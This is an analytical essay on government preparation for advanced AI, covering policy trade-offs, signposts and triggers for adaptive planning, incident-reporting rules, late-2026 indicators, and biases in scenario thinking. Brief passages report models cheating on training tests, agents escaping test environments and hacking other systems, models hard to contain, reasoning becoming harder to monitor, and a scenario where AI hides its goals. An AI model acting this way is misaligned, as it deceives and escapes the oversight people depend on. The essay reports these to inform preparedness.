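The authors, who say they are not security experts, call these figures very rough. The first figure is below 100% because some progress comes from large sets of training data. Much of that data would stay secret, as would model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The plan limits the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model. The public could also see everything that left.

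Whether companies should publish their AI research depends on whether bad regulation or hidden AI projects are the greater danger. The paper treats bad regulation as the greater danger. If research stays secret, the only experts with current knowledge work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate. Publication would let academics and competitors find mistakes in a company's case that its AI is safe. It would also reduce the reward for risky shortcuts, such as developing AI that reasons in a form humans can't read, because rivals would immediately get the method too.

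In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, describes preparing a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI. METR had to justify each request for information in advance, and companies could remove details from what METR shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When more people saw it, they raised considerations that the group had missed. This is one person's account, but it supports the claim that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find.

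Publication helps most in a branch where countries have a verified deal and hidden projects have too little computing power to use what they read. It does harm in a race without a deal, because it gives every rival the leader's best methods. Planned Obsolescence accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable property and that the US would give up much of its lead over China. Because publication can't be undone, a government that isn't sure which branch it is in could start by giving independent auditors much more access, which would leave it free to publish later.

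Securing model weights is a safer choice, because even the most open of these options includes it. The owner of a secure model can still make it available to customers and can release the weights later. One exception is Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage, where peace depends on each country being able to see and disrupt its rivals' projects. Security that keeps foreign governments out completely could make them more likely to attack early.

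### Open-weight models

Two endings of one Centre for Future Generations scenario support opposite conclusions about open models. In A bright winter, progress levels off. Free models keep prices low, people adapt AI to their own languages and needs, and large organisations defend themselves well enough against rising cybercrime. A ban on open models would remove much of what makes this future pleasant.

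In Decentralised mayhem, the open model is much more capable, and its safeguards are meant to survive tampering. Outsiders still break them within months, and a wave of automated attacks follows. The authorities ban the publication of very large models, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation. Small businesses pay the makers of closed models for protection.

These endings differ mainly in how capable the models are, so a government could permit weaker models and require stronger ones to pass tests of resistance to tampering before release. Such a rule would still depend on testers recognising a dangerous model in time, and in CFG's story the safeguards held up only at first.

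Releasing models openly can also both help and harm within a single future. In CFG's Take-off, a Chinese company releases very powerful models, partly to prevent American firms from gaining control of the world economy. Terrorists use one to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and the authorities only just contain it. A ban on open releases would have made that attack harder, but it would also have made American dominance more likely. In Britain's Transformation Economy, where two American companies hold nearly the whole market, a ban would remove one of the few alternatives British hospitals and banks have left.

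All this evidence comes from stories, and because CFG's set leaves out harmless open models, we can't use it to estimate how often openness would end badly.

### Letting computing power grow during a slowdown

Under Plan A, countries hold back improvements in AI methods but keep building data centres. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that building the data centres is like piling up firewood while trying to stop a fire.

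Davidson's estimate uses the plan's own figures. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times faster if it failed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

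A reader commenting on a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some work, such as a week-long experiment, can't go faster however many computers are available. If such work takes up a tenth of the year, about 37 days, then speeding up everything else 25-fold would shorten the year's work to about 50 days, and speeding it up 625-fold would shorten it to about 37. The reply is a good reason to doubt that a year's work could be done in a day, but it is a weaker defence of Plan A, because governments would find five weeks very short too.

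More computing power helps if the deal holds, because developers can then make AI more capable by using larger models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Extra computing power does the most harm where its scarcity would otherwise have slowed AI progress. Davidson gives the example of a world with a 10% risk of extinction and no intelligence explosion, where the extra data centres could make one possible. If extinction was already 99% likely, they could add little to the risk.

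The plan's main protection is the threat to destroy computing capacity if either side cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when both sides hold back, this plan works only if China is willing to strike. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the US could quickly rebuild.

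Davidson, who broadly supports Plan A, leans towards starting with the opposite approach, which is to stop building data centres and let AI methods improve slowly. Improved methods are easier to steal and may produce AI that is harder to understand. But a government can add computers later if this approach proves too dangerous, whereas destroying data centres worth trillions would be very hard. I think this argument is strong while nobody knows whether the deal would last.

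The disputes over publication and computing power are also connected. Plan A lets companies publish methods that are too dangerous to use, so forbidden methods would accumulate as the number of computers grew. A country that broke the deal could start using all those methods at once.

### Bringing development into one project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives a security argument for centralisation, which is that private companies may be unable to protect very powerful AI alone. Earlier RAND research found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

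Centralising AI development in one project helps in scenarios where several companies in one country are cutting corners to beat each other and foreign spies can steal from any of them. A single project can stop for safety tests without losing to a domestic competitor, and the state has only one organisation to guard. Centralisation does harm where the people in charge abuse their position, or where a rival country responds with its own project. The Centre for Future Generations warns that an AI workforce could be built with a single loyalty, which might make a coup possible even in an established democracy.

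Britain's Take-Off shows that a more centralised project may not be more careful. In its scenario, a partnership between the US government and leading American companies still neglects safety as it races China. Britain gets access to the technology months later and has little influence over how the partnership uses it. A smaller country therefore needs to prepare for an American project even if it would never run one itself.

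The pilot rated 13 capabilities, and none was indispensable in the scenario called Winning the AGI Race. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the list may be missing a capability, or that an emergency response can't solve this kind of problem. Either way, a government considering a national project should not count on crisis powers to correct it later. Courts, a legislature or foreign partners would need some control over the project from the start.

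A government can get part of the security benefit without merging any companies. It could share intelligence about spies, vet employees and help protect data centres. This wouldn't stop the companies from racing each other, but it would be much easier to reverse than a merger.

### Retraining workers

Retraining helps when displaced workers can find new jobs that last. In Britain's Augmented Growth scenario, companies create many jobs supervising AI and integrating it into their work, and unemployment stays stable. A course that teaches an accountant to check an AI system's work could pay for itself many times over.

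In CFG's Take-off, governments start large retraining schemes in 2028, then realise that AI might be able to do many of the jobs people are training for within a year. A course that cost £10,000 and raised a worker's pay by £4,000 a year, for example, would take two and a half years to pay for itself. If the new job disappeared after one year, the worker or the taxpayer would have lost £6,000. A ministry that relied on retraining might also delay the income support that people needed more.

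Britain's Transformation Economy scenario falls between these cases. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, mostly in work that requires manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Training for care work or skilled trades would help some of them, but training for another office job might not. Even in Plan A, where a slowdown succeeds, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

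Sarma and colleagues would expand support in response to observed changes in the labour market. But they recommend building the means to deliver it beforehand, including better unemployment insurance and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. Governments may need years to pass the laws and set up the systems. A payment system that can quickly reach ten million people is useful in a recession as well as under mass automation, so it is a safer investment than many places on any one course.

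### Sorting the preparations

The evidence for all these preparations is limited, and none has been tested in the kind of AI emergency it is meant for. In the table, "rated" means Mengesha and colleagues scored the capability against their scenarios.

| Preparation | Type | Where it helps | Where it is wasted or harmful | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agencies and crisis contacts | No-regret | Most emergencies in the pilot | Little cost if unused | Limited: rated, and high under most rules |
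| Joint crisis plans with other countries | No-regret | Most emergencies in the pilot | Little cost if partners refuse to act | Limited: rated, and high under most rules |
| Technical staff who can evaluate AI | No-regret if ready in time | Both early and late AGI | Too late if AGI arrives before they are trained | Weak: Sarma and colleagues and CFG argue for it |
| Cyber defence | No-regret | All five British futures | Less useful if a misaligned AI runs it | Weak: inferred from scenarios |
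| Secure model weights | No-regret, with one exception | Races and futures with widespread misuse | May provoke an attack where peace depends on mutual sabotage | Weak: argument only |
| Tools to cut off AI models and computers | Contingent | Severe loss of control | Idle in slow futures and open to abuse | Limited: rated decisive in about nine of 28 scenarios |
| Strict safety rules in the near term | Contingent | AGI arrives soon | Costs and lost innovation if it arrives late | Weak: argument only |
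| Income support on a very large scale | Contingent | Mass unemployment | Unnecessary if most people find new work | Weak: argument and scenarios |
| Publishing AI research | Branch-dependent | A verified deal with few hidden projects | A race without a deal | Weak: rough estimates and one tester's experience |
| Open-weight models | Branch-dependent | Slow progress with good defences | Powerful models whose safeguards fail | Weak: scenarios only |
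| More computing power during a slowdown | Branch-dependent | The deal lasts | The deal collapses | Weak: calculations from disputed estimates |
| One national AI project | Branch-dependent | Reckless domestic competition and foreign theft | Abuse of power or an arms race | Weak: argument and scenarios |
| Retraining workers | Branch-dependent | New jobs last for years | AI soon takes the new jobs too | Weak for AI: argument and scenarios |

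## How can a plan follow events as they unfold?

A scenario set describes where the world might be in 2030, but it doesn't show a government in 2026 which scenario is unfolding, when events have shifted to another, or which options have closed. In two of Britain's five futures, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive change in AI comes in 2029, so a department could be heading for either without seeing much difference today. By 2029, some options would be gone. For example, no government could recall a powerful open model that a company had published in 2027.

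The Government Office for Science suggests that readers ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure to find out, but it leaves the answers to them. Planners in other fields have developed methods for this that use signposts and triggers. A signpost is an observable fact that planners monitor to tell which future they are moving towards. A trigger is a value of that signpost at which an agreed action or review begins. For example, a labour ministry might use the number of job advertisements for new graduates as a signpost and a fall of 20% in a year as a trigger.

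### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. James Dewar, who wrote the book, starts from an existing plan and works through five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them.
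3. Choose signposts that would show one of these assumptions failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Suppose a government plans to test every powerful AI model shortly before its release. A load-bearing assumption of this plan is that a model can do little harm until the public can use it. The Diplomacy scenario by Özcan and colleagues shows why that assumption is vulnerable. In it, companies use models without safety restrictions for their own research and sell the public much weaker ones. A useful signpost would be the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. As a shaping action, the government could require companies to report internal use. As a hedge, it could train inspectors to test models on company premises.

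The most powerful AI models already appear to be ones the public can't use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A government that tested only models about to go on sale would miss them.

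### Planning what to do next

Dewar's method protects one plan, but planners also need to know what to replace it with when it stops working. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives every action a sell-by date, the point at which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right.

Planners can draw the possible actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one line to another. In one example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Two of the four alternatives would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. A third would last only about five years before planners had to change again. The fourth would work in every scenario but one, so choosing it is risky unless planners can recognise that scenario in time to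 switch.

The method has eight steps. Haasnoot and colleagues tried it on a simplified version of the real problem of managing the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water from the Rhine.

1. Define success, the constraints and the main uncertainties. Success meant a century with no floods, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature.
2. Look for gaps between the objectives and what would happen without new policies. The Dutch scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and a population of 16 million either falling to 12 million or growing to 24 million. Flood risk and demand for the lake's water could both increase.
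3. List possible actions. The Dutch could store more water by raising the lake in spring, draw it down further in dry periods, or reduce demand by growing crops that tolerate salt and drought.
4. Estimate how well each action works and when it expires. The current plan would probably last about 30 years, and improvements within the existing system would add about 10.
5. Join the actions into pathways, leaving out sequences that make no sense.
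6. Choose a few preferred pathways, usually two to four, that suit people with different priorities.
7. Add signposts, triggers and contingency actions. Some of these correct the plan, some defend it against outside problems, and others take advantage of good luck.
8. Decide what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

The fifth step matters because one action can change the cost of the next. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build higher dikes, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. The higher lake would also provide extra water in a drought. If they chose pumps, they would have to adapt the water inlets and shipping locks before they could use more of the lake's water in a drought, which a comparison of the two options only as flood defences would miss.

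AI planners can use the same steps, but a sell-by date in years would be of little use to them, because forecasts for AGI differ by decades, whereas Haasnoot and colleagues assumed that climate and society would change at a steady rate. It makes more sense to state the condition under which an AI policy expires. For example, a rule that companies must monitor the written reasoning of their models expires when models can do dangerous things without writing their reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. A regulator relying on that rule should already be preparing the next policy on its map.

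### Is there enough warning?

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Let D be the time needed to decide, B the time needed to build the response, and W the time between the trigger and the moment the response is needed. The trigger comes early enough only if:

D + B ≤ W

Suppose a government needs 6 months to decide on an AI inspection service and 24 months to build it. A 12-month warning would be 18 months too short. Deciding faster wouldn't be enough, because building alone takes twice as long as the warning. But if the government does 20 months' worth of building beforehand, the remaining 4 months of building and 6 months of deciding fit within the 12 months.

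Officials could lose even those 2 months if they check the signpost only once a quarter, since it might pass the trigger just after a check. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be far too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with one of the triggers they suggest, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. In February 2026, leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take people 12 hours. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or about 2.7 doublings more. If task length doubles every seven months, as an older estimate suggests, models would reach that length in about 19 months. But between March 2024 and February 2026, task length grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three months. At that rate, models would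 need about 8 months.

A government that wanted 30 months' warning before AI could complete two-week projects would therefore have to set its trigger at tasks of about 4 hours on the slower trend, and between 5 and 6 minutes on the faster one. Leading models passed the lower threshold in the spring of 2024, when hardly any minister would have set up an inspection service because AI could complete a five-minute programming task. If progress is fast, a signal that comes early enough may be too weak to persuade anyone. Preparations that take years have to start without a trigger, but a trigger can still start the last few months of work.

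### Should a trigger be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues suggest a second trigger, reached when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Each of their triggers starts a review of plans that assume AGI is far away, but doesn't set a fixed response. The RAND researchers also warn against tying automatic responses to indicators. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. The RAND researchers argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people dispute its meaning when AI crosses it, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

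The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have let those milestones pass because nobody had agreed what to do about them. Agreeing beforehand also saves time. In the inspection example, a government that has already decided needs to complete only 12 months of building before the warning, instead of 18.

A binding rule can still fail if people dispute whether its conditions have been met. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can prevent countries from acting together. A company facing an expensive shutdown would have a strong incentive to dispute the test result that triggered it.

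How automatic a trigger should be depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. If being unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing needlessly, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. An automatic trigger makes sense for sending in more inspectors, because a mistake wastes only some salaries. Stopping a company's largest training run by mistake would cost far more, so a required review would be better there, with a deadline and a named official who must decide.

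The evidence that officials watch for should also match the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues argue that an AI able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Officials who wait for commercial use would respond too late. To detect the capability earlier, they need access to models before release and people able to test them.

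### How developers' own triggers have held up

Some AI companies have voluntarily adopted if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability in advance (the "if") and says what it will do if a model turns out to have it (the "then"), so nobody has to predict when that will happen.

These commitments have had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. The Government Office for Science cites the company's announcement as evidence that AI systems crossed critical thresholds for misuse that year.

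Promises to slow down have proved weaker. Mengesha and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on competitors taking verifiable measures. *TIME* described the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Two episodes at one company aren't much evidence, but they fit companies' commercial incentives. A company can keep selling its models while it adds protections, but it could lose customers to a rival if it slows down.

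Anthropic's condition is understandable for a single company, but if every developer adopted it, each would wait for the others and none would slow down first. A government could avoid this by imposing the same rule on all of them at once, but it would need to know when a model had crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them. The idea's early proponents had states in mind, but states still lack much of what they would need to enforce it.

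### Triggers that depend on incidents

Governments have started to set their own triggers through laws that require AI incidents to be reported. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act since August. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such rules would catch the incidents that matter. They designed a procedure with eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, and whether it crossed borders. They applied it to ten cases and found that five warranted international action, two an alert and three no international response.

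The biggest problem Gomez and colleagues found in existing laws is that most triggers require somebody to confirm harm first. In their reading, California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a company may notice the theft at once and never learn what the thief did with the model. In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die. They propose the same treatment for stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and developers losing control of their models.

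Thresholds based on the size of an incident can also miss harm that builds up from many smaller ones. One Californian threshold is met only if an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Each image might count as a minor or moderate incident, and their combined harm would never count under a rule that assesses each incident separately. The EU's rules for financial companies, by contrast, require them to combine related computer failures that have the same cause.

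Gomez and colleagues' procedure doesn't fully solve this. The assessors escalated the images after grouping them, which should have required a severity of at least 4 out of 5. But Gomez and colleagues report that, by the scale's numerical definitions, the case reached only level 3 in every category of harm. The assessors used their judgement to reach the answer Gomez and colleagues wanted, so a different team might have reached another result.

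Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and investigate when losses rise above it. The trigger would then be an abnormal change in how common or severe the harm is.

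A trigger based on annual change works for sudden changes but could miss slow ones. Suppose a regulator investigates any annual increase above 10% in a particular harm, and the harm grows by 5% a year. The trigger never goes off, but after 20 years the harm is more than two and a half times as common. A gradual loss of human influence, of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, could pass unnoticed in the same way. The regulator would need a second trigger that compares today's level with the level in a fixed starting year.

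All these triggers also depend on who has the data. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting and agreed definitions of harm, so that regulators can compare companies' figures.

### What the indicators show in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues describe five indicators and what each showed at the start of 2026. Several of those readings are now out of date.

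The first is reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Early in the year, leading models matched experts on some tests that are hard to pass by memorising, but were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the set's revised fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Models can't memorise answers to unsolved problems, so this is strong evidence that current methods can produce new reasoning, at least where a computer can check the result.

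Automation of AI research has advanced less evenly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one safety proposal from each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Outsiders can't easily tell how close AI is to automating half of all AI research. The companies could measure this, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure unless their competitors do too.

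The economic signposts have moved, but the reasons are still in dispute. At the start of the year, AI had no visible effect on national statistics. In November, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and that the researchers who made the estimate saw AI as a possible cause. Canada's statistics agency found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A trigger based on white-collar employment might therefore go off for reasons unrelated to AI. That would hardly matter for unemployment benefits, which people need however they lost their jobs, but it would matter a great deal for a tax on automation.

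Investment shows no sign of stopping. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at between $100 million and $1 billion. Anthropic has since disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). These figures measure different things, but a company that expected progress to stop would probably not make such commitments.

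The security reading is probably the most out of date. Sarma and colleagues wrote that models knew a lot about sensitive subjects but had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

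These five indicators cover security and the three disputes about current methods, adoption and takeoff. They leave out alignment, concentration of control and cooperation between governments, which determine how most of the published scenarios end. A government using RAND's list would need to add indicators for these, such as how much of a model's reasoning people can still read, how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals, and whether inspectors from one country can enter another's data centres.

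### Which scenarios have lost support?

Of the scenarios, CFG's Plateau fits events least well. By late 2026 in that scenario, progress has levelled off, investors won't pay for larger training runs, and talk of an AI arms race has largely faded. The mathematics results and spending commitments contradict the first two claims. On the third, the United States and China announced a formal dialogue in September, including a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Setting up such a channel suggests that both governments still worry about the technology.

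| Scenario | What it expects | Evidence by late 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG: Plateau | Progress and funding stall by late 2026 | Rapid progress and very large spending commitments | Much weaker |
| CFG: Big AI | A few American firms dominate, and a shortage of chips holds China back | American firms lead, but the best Chinese models are only months behind | Mixed |
| CFG: Diplomacy | Companies keep their strongest models internal, and an alarming incident leads to cooperation | Stronger internal models and a US–China dialogue, but no binding limits | Somewhat stronger |
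| CFG: Arms race | A secret American state project begins in 2026 | A secret project might leave no public sign | Unclear |
| CFG: Take-off | AI greatly speeds up AI research during 2026 and 2027 | Real advances, but companies hold the best data | Somewhat stronger |
| UK: Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Progress slows after 2028, and AI still produces few new insights in 2030 | AI already contributes to solving open problems in mathematics | Weaker on ability, still open on jobs and adoption |
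| UK: Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work by about 2029 or 2030 | Fast progress, with disputed effects on jobs | Stronger, but hard to tell apart |
| UK: Take-Off | From 2029, AI exceeds experts and hides its goals | Models are getting harder to monitor | Too early to judge |

Some of Plateau's details came true, including the routine use of coding agents and models that cheat on the tests used to train them. These successes don't favor Plateau over faster scenarios, which include the same things. A signpost is informative only if it is more likely on one branch than on another. Suppose a planner thinks a slow and a fast branch are equally likely, then sees something four times as likely on the fast one. The odds are now four to one, which gives the fast branch an 80% chance.

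Plateau's dates have proved wrong, but a plateau could still come later. In Britain's two slow scenarios, progress continues until 2028, so events in 2026 cannot rule them out. However, their description of AI in 2030 as still limited at producing novel insights already looks too modest. Only the middle trajectory in the British set lists mathematics among the subjects in which AI far outperforms experts, and this is much closer to what has happened. A department could keep Slow Burn as a future in which businesses are reluctant to use AI, but it should rewrite the section on what AI can do.

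AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so officials could not tell which one is coming by testing its abilities. They would have to watch whether employers let AI act without approval, how many displaced workers find new jobs, and how much of the market the two largest AI companies hold.

### When to rewrite the scenarios

Signposts can also show when a whole set of scenarios needs replacing. The US national planning scenarios date from the mid-2000s, and most concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues describe how this fixed set continued to shape the government's list of necessary capabilities long after the threats had changed. Even officials who followed the resulting plans exactly could have prepared for the wrong emergencies.

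Britain's Government Office for Science kept its 2023 AI scenarios current by reviewing and rewriting them in 2026. It renamed the scenario called "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. In the scenario about job losses, it raised the score for adoption from 3 to 5, reasoning that many more firms would have to use AI before unemployment could rise so far. It also explained each change in an annex, so departments that had used the old scenarios could see which of their conclusions to check.

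The office wrote the first set in 2023 but published it only in April 2025, by which time much of its evidence was old. If the next revision also takes three years, it will appear in mid-2029, the year in which AI surpasses human experts in Take-Off. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revising scenarios whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance. For the British set, one signpost could be AI doing something that it still struggles to do in 2030 in the slowest scenario. Judging by the mathematics results, AI would have reached that signpost within six months of publication.

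## Does scenario planning improve decisions, and how can it mislead?

Keeping scenarios up to date takes work, which is worthwhile only if scenarios help people decide. Psychologists have found that detailed stories distort people's sense of what is likely. Other researchers have found benefits, such as less biased choices, but they have rarely checked whether those choices led to better results.

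### Why a detailed story seems more likely

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants about the coming year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

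The same pattern appeared when Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about a flood, and again in a question about oil. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high guesses.

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and relations end | 0.47% |
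| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Causal links seem to cause much of this error. In another experiment, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. AI storylines are full of causal links. For example, a theft leads to a race, which leads a company to skip its safety tests. Each link makes the story more convincing but adds another event that has to happen for the story to come true.

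The forecasters in Istanbul may have been more sensible than their answers suggest. Each saw only one version of the question, and the mention of Poland may have reminded some of a danger that the other group overlooked. If so, the forecasters who saw the short version gave estimates that were too low, and the scenario helped the others. But the students in the heart attack experiment saw both options side by side, and most still chose the impossible answer.

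Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when questions use frequencies instead of probabilities. Planners could ask in how many of 1,000 imagined futures China steals a leading AI model, and in how many of those a race follows. This wording makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first.

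### What a chain of likely steps adds up to

Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that the first three all happen is about 51%, and the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities through scenarios overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the same plan failing.

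This calculation can also make a story look less likely than it is, because the steps in a good story are rarely independent. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of nine later steps has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 50% chance. Critics who multiply probabilities therefore need to estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones.

An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If people could lose control of AI in five ways that could not happen together, each with a 4% chance, the total chance would be 20%. Ruling out one of them would reduce the total only to 16%. The AI Futures Project accepts that even a writer's best guess about the future may not be very likely. It is therefore easy to show that the exact events of *AI 2027* are improbable, but this is only weak evidence against the danger the story describes.

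### What happened when experts imagined more futures

Scenario consultants claim that their exercises cure overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Econlib (2006), says they ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual, then build a full story of what could lead to each. Tetlock tried the technique on political experts as part of a 20-year study of their forecasts, published in 2005. LeCompte summarises the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review named after Tetlock's book.

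Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea. Scenario exercises mostly confused the foxes, although the exercises were expected to help hedgehogs think more like foxes.

Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change. The effect was stronger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and for foxes than for hedgehogs. People raised the probability of each scenario they imagined without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities could add up to well over 100%, and more detail made this worse.

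An invented example shows how this could harm a forecast. Before the exercise, an expert gives a country a 60% chance of staying as it is, a 20% chance of improving and a 20% chance of getting worse. After imagining each future in detail, the expert gives 50%, 40% and 50%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of no change has then fallen from 60% to about 36%, although the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

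When Tetlock's experts saw that their numbers were illogical, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially foxes' forecasts.

That last result may not carry over to AI. Tetlock's experts already expected too much political change, so imagining more of it made their forecasts worse. Todd found that most people have underestimated recent AI progress, and vivid stories of rapid change might correct that mistake. But probabilities that add up to 140% are wrong in any field. Workshop organisers can guard against this by asking participants to divide 100 points among the scenarios and "something else", both before and after the exercise.

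The exercises did have one clear benefit, which was helping experts remember their old forecasts more accurately. Experts tend to remember these forecasts as better than they were, but they partly corrected this error when Tetlock had them think through the conditions they had faced at the time.

### Evidence that scenarios help

Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments. The experts' confidence in an investment rose or fell depending on how it fared in the scenario they had read, and they came to prefer more flexible options.

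A preference for flexibility helps a company that can add a second warehouse later, but not a government whose preparations have to start early.

Evidence about accuracy comes from a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes how the organisers trained some participants in probability and others in scenario development. The scenario training took less than an hour a year. Participants learned to question assumptions, identify what drives events, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure that their probabilities added up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do.

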